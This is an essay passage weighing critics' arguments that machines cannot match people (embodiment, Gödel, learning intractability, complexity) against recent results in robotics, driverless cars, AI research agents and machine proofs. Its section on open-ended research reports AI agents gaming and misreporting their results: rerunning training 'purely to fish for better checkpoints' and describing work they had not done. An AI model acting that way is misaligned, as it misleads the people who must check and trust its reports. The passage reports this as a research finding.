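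Searle thought understanding was a biological process, like digestion, that depends on the particular powers of the brain. He also regarded the brain as a machine and allowed that people might build another with the same powers, so he didn't think understanding was limited to living things. He did not explain how anyone would recognise such a machine, and by his own argument, talking to it would not help.

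## Physical skill and open-ended research

Searle tied understanding to the biology of the brain, but his argument set no limit on what machines could do. Dreyfus tied intelligence to the living body, and argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that a digital computer could not match people at everyday tasks because it has no body like theirs. He argued that putting it on wheels and giving it an arm would not help. Robots are still much worse than people at ordinary housework, so this limit has lasted longer than the ones critics set for chess, translation and conversation.

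### Why intelligence might need a body

In 1637 the philosopher René Descartes argued that a machine could always be told apart from a human, because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action, while reason works in any situation. He concluded that people have an immaterial soul. Dreyfus replied that a modern computer has so many possible states that this argument may prove little. He suggested that machines fall short because they lack a body that moves itself and is involved in the world, not because they lack a soul.

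Dreyfus's own argument starts from perception. Someone who expects water but drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first, and recognises the milk's other qualities, such as whether it is sour, only after thinking of milk. Dreyfus inferred that people start with a vague expectation of the whole and fill in the details, whereas a digital computer has to build the whole out of definite details. He thought these expectations were bodily skills, like a dancer's feel for a rhythm. Since he also thought that all intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns in this way, he concluded that no digital computer could behave intelligently.

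The weak step in Dreyfus's argument is the one from how perception works to the need for a body. His most striking example was speech recognition, in which the meaning people expect a sentence to have affects how they hear each sound. Programs without bodies now transcribe telephone calls about as well as professionals do, and they too use the rest of the sentence to interpret each sound.

Dreyfus had a stronger case about movement. To pick up a block, the robots of his time calculated the positions of the block and the arm, then a path between them. This calculation grows quickly with the number of joints. If a program divides each joint's range into 100 positions, an arm with six joints has 100⁶ configurations, or a trillion. Minsky had built a six-jointed arm by 1965, and Dreyfus repeated a rumour that nobody had yet programmed it to move at all. He thought that people skip the geometry,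 and that someone who touches something useful while waving a hand about at random needs only the principle "Do that again" from then on.

Developers now train many robots in roughly this way. A neural network takes in camera images and the positions of the joints, and outputs the next short stretch of movement. Training adjusts its weights to reproduce the movements people made while steering the robot, and sometimes also to make successful attempts more likely. The network does not search through a trillion configurations. Dreyfus had doubted that a robot could play ping-pong, because it would have to finish its calculations before the ball arrived. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat all the beginners and about half the intermediate players, and lost to all the more advanced players.

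Dreyfus ruled out only robots controlled by digital computers. He saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial body from components "sufficiently like those which make up a human being". No computer-controlled robot is yet as handy as a person, but the argument he gave for why none could be has already failed for speech, so his claim holds only as a description of robots so far.

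### Moravec's paradox

In his 1972 survey, printed in Lighthill and colleagues, Lighthill wrote that the difficulty of coordinating hand and eye seemed to hold out "negligible hope of approaching human levels of achievement". He was reporting what "some able research workers" had concluded after trying to build robots, though he plainly found it convincing. Even the coordination that an octopus can learn had proved a formidable engineering problem. He gave no timeframe and did not argue that the problem was insoluble.

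In the same survey he described a system for landing large aircraft that already surpassed people at this physical skill. The British authorities had certified it after asking for proof that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. But landing is a single, well-defined task with good instruments, while manual work involves handling thousands of different objects, many of them soft, slippery or half hidden.

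Dreyfus quotes Simon as saying that a flexible central nervous system would be feasible "long before" comparably flexible senses, hands or legs. The best-known version of this idea is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

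Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, efficient brain machinery that does both without effort or awareness. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still bad at it, so it feels hard, and a machine can outperform them without being very good. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

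This explains chess and housework well, but not vision or language. Vision is as old as movement, yet networks could recognise objects in photographs years before they could write a coherent essay. Language is recent in evolutionary terms, yet programmers struggled with it for half a century. The supply of data fits this pattern better. The web is full of text and labelled photographs, but until recently hardly anyone recorded what hands do. In late 2025 the robotics company Generalist reported that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of manipulation, or about 31 years, whereas the text that LeCun described would take a person 170,000 years to read.

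Neither explanation implies that robots will always be clumsy. Engineers don't have to repeat evolution, and companies can collect more data. In his 1988 book, Moravec himself expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

### Robots at work

Industrial robots have welded cars for decades, but mostly in places where every part arrives in the same position. Warehouse work is a better test of dexterity because the objects vary. In 2025 Amazon's engineers described a robot that pushes items into partly full fabric bins. It had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse, and the engineers reported that it packed about as fast and as densely as people. Amazon said that its robots of this type could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of items it stocks, and that people dealt with the rest.

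Homes are much harder for robots. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 competition, tested robots on 50 household chores in a detailed simulation, such as putting away Halloween decorations. The winning program scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished chores. People had completed the same chores 10,000 times by steering the same simulated robot to provide training examples, so the low score was due to the program rather than the robot's body.

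Tests on real robots had similar results. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tried its robots on everyday tasks that an outside roboticist had proposed as a challenge, including turning a sock the right way out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. With a few hours of demonstrations for each task, the robots succeeded in about half of their attempts, while most adults would rarely fail at any of the tasks.

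Long chores are difficult partly because small errors add up. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it will finish without a mistake in only

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54 percent

of attempts. People make slips too, but they usually notice and pick up what they dropped, and robots are only beginning to learn this.

These results are about a year old, and robots have been improving quickly, so the gap may be smaller now. Robots still can't do the full range of household work as well as an ordinary adult, but no critic has given a good argument that they never will.

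### Turning across traffic

Machines have made more public progress in driving than in any other physical skill. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of a task that computers could not easily take over. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic faces many sights and sounds from cars, lights, shop fronts, trees and perhaps a traffic policeman. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine" anyone discovering rules that could reproduce the driver's behaviour.

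The doubt was reasonable, since in March 2004 the best entry in a US government race for driverless vehicles had covered only about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. Part of turning across oncoming traffic is simple arithmetic. If an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second, it will arrive in four seconds, so a driver who needs five seconds to cross should wait. The hard part is judging whether the oncoming car will slow down, or whether someone on the kerb is about to step out. Driverless cars now make these predictions with neural networks trained on recorded traffic, so nobody had to work out all the rules.

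Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and publishes the differences. The approximate numbers of crashes in the table are calculated from those differences.

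| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |

The company did this analysis itself, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. An earlier analysis by Waymo (2026), covering 220 million miles, gave almost the same percentages. Both analyses count every crash a Waymo car was in, whoever was at fault. The figures are weak evidence about deaths alone, because Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over this distance. The cars can also request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, so their record is not quite that of a machine working alone.

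Their failures are the kind one would expect from Levy and Murnane's example of the policeman. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars after some entered closed freeway lanes and others did not stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days before the company filed the recalls. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state said three of them had driven into construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

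Software updates don't always fix such faults. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes an investigation into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025, but the US road safety regulator found that most of the reported incidents happened afterward.

Machines can now turn left across traffic, which Levy and Murnane had described as a barrier. Machines still cannot drive everywhere an ordinary licensed adult can, including through roadworks and past a policeman waving his arms. Levy and Murnane's claim was about written rules and the technology of 2004, and it does not suggest that such driving is impossible.

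### Lovelace's objection

The claim that machines cannot be original is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She suggested that it might compose elaborate music, but she thought any originality would belong to the people who had written its instructions.

Turing answered the general doctrine that people later made of Ada Lovelace's remark. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He blamed the doctrine on a false assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. People who write a program know its rules but may not know what those rules will lead to. Turing expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind,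 so the machine deserved no credit. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

Turing's best answer to the objection that machines can only do what they are ordered to do was that machines could learn. He predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was happening inside it. AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is an example. The program played a move that professional commentators at first suspected was a mistake, and its network estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. DeepMind's programmers had not ordered it, and none of them played Go well enough to have thought of it.

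AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which refutes the doctrine if it means that machines can never produce anything new. If it means instead that the credit always belongs to the programmers, it can't be tested, because a defender could say that about any result.

### Research without an answer key

Games and proofs have clear criteria for success. In much research, people also have to decide which questions are worth asking, what evidence would answer them and when to abandon an idea. In 2026, several groups tested whether AI could do this, and it did poorly.

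Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a way of training language models as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Its score was the share of the human method's improvement that it achieved:

(model's result − starting result) / (human result − starting result)

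If the starting method solved 50 percent of a set of problems and the human method solved 60 percent, a model that reached 51.5 percent would score 15 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 2 percent, which amounts to no improvement. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, add that Sol's score would be 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training.

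Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still did not match its result. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the published method but gave up after discouraging experiments.

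The score compares the model with a published success, which most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched either. A score of 15 percent therefore does not mean that the model is 15 percent as good as a typical researcher. The model's exaggeration is a more serious problem, because someone has to check everything it reports.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of credit to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded Claude's papers from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

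The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. They also proposed ideas much like the authors' own first ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work, and they finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

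Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that members of the team are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. But the specific faults are hard to explain by bias. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

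A larger test, reported in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also covered the natural sciences. Ten scientists proposed follow-up studies to their own papers and set the conditions that a good one would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted 15 such studies, with no time limit. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 submissions, while six agents never passed it.

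This standard was strict, since a submission failed if it missed a single condition, and many published papers might fail too. GPT-6 Astra also graded the submissions, so it could have favoured its own work. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs closely and found no significant misrepresentation of results, so such dishonesty seems to depend on the model and the task.

Machines have not yet shown that they can do open-ended research at the level of a good professional. But these studies tested particular models, and none of them gives a reason why machines could never do it. A reader of the team's essay objected to the word "yet" in its title and asked what it was based on. The best answer is the rate of improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of tasks that models complete half the time,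 based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. On mostly software tasks, this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. But a computer can check the answers to those tasks, so the trend is much weaker evidence about when a model will recognise that its own idea is not worth pursuing.

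## Mathematical arguments that general AI is impossible

Some critics have used mathematics to argue that general AI is impossible. If such an argument is sound, nobody will ever build a general AI, however well machines have done so far. Clumsiness and poor judgment in research, by contrast, are faults of particular machines, and later machines may not share them.

### Gödel's theorem

Lucas's 1961 argument is the best known of these. It starts from a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so exactly that a machine could check every step. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and construct a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement".

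If F proved G, F could confirm by calculation that the proof exists, and so would also prove that G is false. That would make F inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, and since G is just the statement that F cannot prove G, G is true. Gödel also showed that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

Lucas turned this theorem against the idea that minds are machines. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). A computer that produces theorems by following a program is in effect a formal system, so the argument can run like this:

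1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what a human mathematician can establish about whole numbers, and call its formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its statement G.
3. The mathematician can establish that F is consistent.
4. G is true if F is consistent, so the mathematician can establish G.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. No machine matches the mathematician.

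### Can people know that they are consistent?

Most logicians who have written about the argument reject premise 3, for a reason the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already explained in *Minds and Machines* (1960). A person can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To prove more than F can, the person has to know that F is consistent. But if F captures everything the person can establish about numbers, it would be so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was consistent by reading it.

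Lucas replied that people are basically consistent. In standard logic, a system that contains one contradiction can prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves take something back. He compared human contradictions to the occasional malfunctions of a sound machine. But correcting the contradictions one notices doesn't show there are no others. In 1902 Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of a work that derived arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the laws led to a contradiction about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Frege, one of the best logicians who ever lived, had worked on the system for years without noticing the contradiction.

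In a later defence, Lucas argued that anyone who claims a particular machine is equivalent to a human mind must be prepared to say that it is consistent, and that he can then use that assurance to establish G. But this compares a person who has received extra information with a machine that hasn't. If someone gives the machine the same assurance as a new axiom, it can prove G as well. Lucas objected that it is then a different machine, with a new unprovable statement of its own. But by the same standard, the assurance also changes Lucas, since he can establish more after hearing it than he could before.

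The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the point more simply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but it doesn't follow that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Penrose stated his conclusion more carefully in 1994, when he wrote that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. An algorithm is sound if it yields only truths. This version is much easier to accept, but it leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use an algorithm whose soundness they cannot know. Gödel thought that, for all anyone had proved, a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist and people might even discover it, though they could never prove the equivalence.

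Penrose tried to close this gap with another argument. Suppose a mathematician learned that all her reasoning followed the system F. Because she trusts her own reasoning, she would conclude that F, together with the new fact that she is F, is sound. She could then establish the Gödel statement for this enlarged system. This is a contradiction, because the enlarged system cannot prove that statement but is supposed to contain all her reasoning. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from her certainty that her own reasoning is sound. He argued that any reasoner with that certainty, human or machine, would reach a contradiction, so nobody should be certain of it.

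In 1947, before Lucas or Penrose wrote, Turing pointed out a different weakness in the argument when he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem concerns machines that never retract a statement. A machine that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them, as mathematicians do, is not limited in the same way.

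Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he looked for them in microtubules, the tiny tubes that give cells their shape. For the idea to work, quantum states in the microtubules would have to last at least a thousandth of a second, long enough to affect the firing of nerve cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such states would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions, but nobody has found a physical process of the kind Penrose needs. Penrose also allowed that people might one day build a device that used the same physics as the brain, so his argument applies only to computers.

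### What machines have proved

Whatever its flaws, the argument made it natural to expect mathematics to be the last subject in which machines would compete with people. Dreyfus had classed theorem proving in undecidable mathematics as a complex formal activity, a category in which he expected little from computers. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would defeat general programs for finding proofs.

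Language models get around the explosion of possible steps much as AlphaZero did in Go, by proposing a few that look promising and ignoring the rest. They write many of their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones, whoever wrote the proof. In September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which human mathematicians had been working towards since 2024. The translation took 11 days, 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). People already knew that the theorem was true, so the task tested care and stamina, but new theorems followed within weeks.

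On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven, typically using about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

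The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

He extended it to other values, including complex numbers, and guessed that all its zeros, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263.

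In August 2026 Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it raised the share of zeros proved to be on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof that he had found with Claude. By his account, he chose the strategy of carrying over an argument from a simpler setting, where mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps, and near the end it was far ahead of him. He published the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

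The whole proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read. A day later, the organisations behind Lean announced that they had "full confidence" in it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) explains that they had compared the statement proved in Alpöge's library with the standard one, which number theorists had examined beforehand, and had run several independent checkers on the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks on all 175,187 files. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and one independent checker finished in less than half an hour.

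Machines had less human work to build on in the invariant subspace problem. An operator transforms every point of a space in a regular way, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In spaces with infinitely many dimensions, a point is an endless list of numbers. One simple operator shifts the list along by one place and puts a zero at the front. Lists that start with zero still start with zero after the shift, so they form an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every operator that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space.

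Every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space of two or more dimensions has an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones. Per Enflo and Charles Read showed in the 1980s that this is false for some infinite-dimensional spaces. That left the question open for Hilbert space, the kind most used in physics, where lengths and angles behave as in ordinary geometry. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator on Hilbert space with only trivial invariant subspaces. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal Claude model found the proof on 14 November, after reading a construction from one of OpenAI's October results on an easier version of the problem. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on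 the wording.

Claude built the operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones. Each starts from a finite block that sends every point to zero when applied enough times. Claude joined copies of these blocks with small perturbations, so that no part of the space stays closed off from the rest. OpenAI had kept its blocks apart in a way that still allowed invariant subspaces.

A Lean check guarantees that a formal statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that the Lean version of Claude's proof differs from the paper in a few details, such as the kind of limit it uses. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) addresses the more important worry, that the formal statement might not express the intended problem. It traced every definition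 and found that the statement is about Hilbert space, not one of the spaces that Enflo and Read had already dealt with. The proof also passed three separate checkers. The proof failed, as it should, when the auditors removed the requirement that the subspace be "closed" (contain all its limit points), because the statement is false without that requirement.

### What these results say about the argument

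Dreyfus's and Lighthill's doubts about machine mathematics turned out to be wrong. But no number of machine proofs would refute Lucas's argument, because he claimed only that for any given machine there is a truth that people can see but the machine cannot prove. He never denied that machines can produce derivations in a formal system, and every one of these proofs is such a derivation. Given unlimited time, a program could find a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, by listing all possible Lean proofs in order of length.

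The argument from Gödel's theorem matters little for AGI. Nearly everything in mathematics journals follows from the standard axioms of set theory, so a machine restricted to those axioms could in principle do almost all the work that mathematicians publish. The theorem would stop it from proving an unusual statement about its own axioms, but hardly anyone needs that statement.

The checks on the Riemann proof also illustrate the trouble with premise 3. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, a checker could accept a "proof" of anything. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they can never accept a false theorem, but that proof is "relative to set theory", according to the Lean community blog. By Gödel's theorem, if Lean's logic is consistent, any proof of its consistency must assume something that the logic can't prove. Mathematicians trust that their axioms are consistent because nobody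 has found a contradiction in about a century of use, not because they can see this directly.

Individual judgement is even less reliable. In January 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every operator on Hilbert space has a non-trivial invariant subspace. Within days someone found a gap, and they withdrew the proof. In 2023 Enflo, who had solved the problem for other spaces, posted a paper with the same conclusion. Claude's counterexample shows that all three were wrong. If good mathematicians can't rule out an error in a single paper, they can hardly guarantee that everything they will ever conclude is consistent.

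A current language model can also do what Lucas did. When asked about the Gödel statement for set theory, it will explain that the statement is true if set theory is consistent, and that most mathematicians believe it is. Penrose would answer that the model doesn't understand what it has written. The dispute then returns to Searle's question of whether a machine that produces the right answers understands them, and the machine's performance can't settle that.

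### A proof about learning

More recent arguments target machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future would be "at best decoys" of human intelligence.

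They made the conditions generous. An imaginary engineer may use any learning method she likes, and she can draw error-free examples of how people behave in various situations. She has to find a program, no longer than a set length, that satisfies

P(its response is one that a person might give) ≥ chance + ε

Here chance is the probability that a random response would be acceptable, and ε is a small margin above chance, which may shrink as situations become more complicated, though not too quickly. If a person might sensibly give 2 of 100 possible responses, chance is 2 percent, and the program has to give an acceptable response only slightly more often than that.

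The proof connects the engineer's task to a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. The problem starts with a source of examples, each a string of *n* ones and zeros labeled "yes" or "no". Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved results that make problems of this kind at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the engineer had a fast method that always worked, she could run it on some of the examples and decide by testing whether the resulting program beat chance on new ones. Computers could then solve every problem in NP quickly with the help of random numbers, which almost no computer scientist believes.

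The reasoning is valid for a method that must work on every source of examples. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objected that nobody has justified applying it to human behaviour, which is one particular source. Some sources are certainly impossible to learn from in practice. If the labels come from a good cipher with a secret 256-bit key, a short program predicts all of them, but finding it could mean trying up to 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 10⁷⁷. Human behaviour, by contrast, is full of regularities, most of which people learn from each other.

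Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. For example, LeCun's network for reading digits used the same small detectors all over the image, which suited handwriting but would have been useless against a cipher.

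A defender could fairly reply that nobody has shown human behaviour to be an easy source to learn from either, but that leaves open a question that van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have settled. Children are another difficulty for their argument, since a child learns to behave like the people around it from far fewer examples than a language model is trained on. If children can do this because they are born with brains suited to the task, then a learner with the right bias can succeed, as Guerzhoy said.

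The proof would also have ruled out things that machines have done for decades. It doesn't require the examples to be about human behaviour in general. If the situations are images of handwritten digits and the responses are "it's a seven" or "it isn't", the same steps show that no fast method can learn to do even slightly better than chance on every source of such examples. In 1989, LeCun's network classified handwritten digits correctly about 95 percent of the time. Typed conversation is also a counterexample, at least on a natural reading of the definition, because chatbots give responses that a person might give far more often than random strings of words would.

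Intractability concerns how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so success at one size doesn't contradict the result of van Rooij and colleagues. The same point weakens their conclusion just as much, because human situations also come in limited sizes. Such a result may imply little in practice. For example, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect chess on a board of *n* by *n* squares takes exponential time, and their theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about NP. Computers still beat the best human players on the ordinary 8 by 8 board, because they don't have to play perfectly and the board is small.

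### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible. In their view, human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Computers can only execute mathematics, so engineers would need a mathematical model of that system to reproduce human intelligence in a computer. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model a complex system well enough to do this.

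They call a system complex if, besides having many parts, it exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and can develop new kinds of parts and interactions. Equations that describe such a system now may therefore stop fitting it later. For the same reason, they say, past data do not fairly represent its future behaviour, and a program trained on them will fail when something new happens. The solar system is simple by comparison, because its few large bodies obey fixed laws.

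The critics are right that nobody can predict in detail what a particular brain will do. But engineers who want a machine as capable as a person don't have to predict any person. Even a one-line program can produce a sequence that nobody can predict for long if they have measured its starting value slightly wrong. The program takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. If two runs start from values that differ by one ten-millionth, the gap roughly doubles at each step, and after about 25 steps the two sequences are unrelated.

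This example answers only part of their argument, because its rule is fixed and a brain's behaviour has no known rule. It does show that a system can be unpredictable without being impossible to match. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without modelling his brain, and language models translate without modelling a translator's brain. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that general ability can only be achieved by modelling the brain, and the brain's complexity is not a reason to think so.

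Their point about past data is stronger. Trained systems often fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Waymo's cars did at closed freeway lanes. But such failure is not inevitable. The best models learned the rules of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, and Claude's counterexample was by definition not among the solved problems in its training data. City traffic, made up of people reacting to each other, also fits the description of a complex system, and driverless cars get through most of it with fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The weather is another chaotic system. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of weather records, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90 percent of the measures its developers compared.

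Before the book appeared, Landgrebe and Smith had argued in *There Is No General AI* (2019) that mathematics rules out a machine that masters human dialogue in its full generality. The paper's subtitle said that computers cannot pass the Turing test. They accepted that machine learning had worked for translation and could handle dialogue in restricted settings, but denied that anyone could extend it to open conversation. Six years later, judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment talked about whatever they liked for five minutes and took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they chose the real person.

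"Full generality" is a higher standard than five minutes of small talk, and a machine might still fail to sustain a friendship for years. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument gives no reason for a machine to fail only after a certain time, since the other person's brain is as complex in the first minute as in the thousandth hour.

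## Counting the claims that fell and those that stand

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that computers cannot pass the Turing test lasted six years, while Bar-Hillel's claim about translation lasted more than sixty. No test can settle Searle's claim about understanding. Any total depends on which claims are counted, so the rule for including them has to come first.

Each row of the table below gives one claim by one critic or team about one capability, in the strongest form that the critic's own words support. Where the critic named no level of performance, the level is that of an ordinary adult. A claim falls in the first year that a machine reaches the level, and the lag is the number of years between the claim and its fall. Dates marked "about" could be off by two or three years. The sixteen claims are well known but are not a complete list. Dreyfus has three rows because he made three different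 kinds of claim.

| Critic and year | Capability | Strength | Level named | Verdict | Year it fell | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Translation without a human editor | Principle | Average qualified translator | Fallen | About 2024 | 64 |
| Lucas, 1961 | Equalling the human mind | Principle | None | Untestable | – | – |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Amateur chess | Status report | Amateur | Fallen | 1968 | 3 |
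| Dreyfus, 1965 | Riddles and similar informal tasks | Method-bound | None | Fallen | About 2023 | 58 |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Translation of general scientific text | Time-bound | A scientist's own English | Fallen | About 2024 | 58 |
| Pierce, 1969 | Typing out general speech | Method-bound | None | Fallen | 2017 | 48 |
| Lighthill, 1972 | Learning and using broad knowledge before 2000 | Time-bound | None | Fallen | About 2022 | 50 |
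| Dreyfus, 1972 | Everyday physical tasks | Method-bound | Adult | Standing | – | 54 so far |
| Searle, 1980 | Understanding | Principle | None | Untestable | – | – |
| Kasparov, 1989 | Beating him at chess | Principle | World champion | Fallen | 1997 | 8 |
| Hut, 1997 | Beating people at Go within a century | Time-bound | Best players | Fallen | 2016 | 19 |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Turning left across traffic | Method-bound | None | Fallen | 2020 | 16 |
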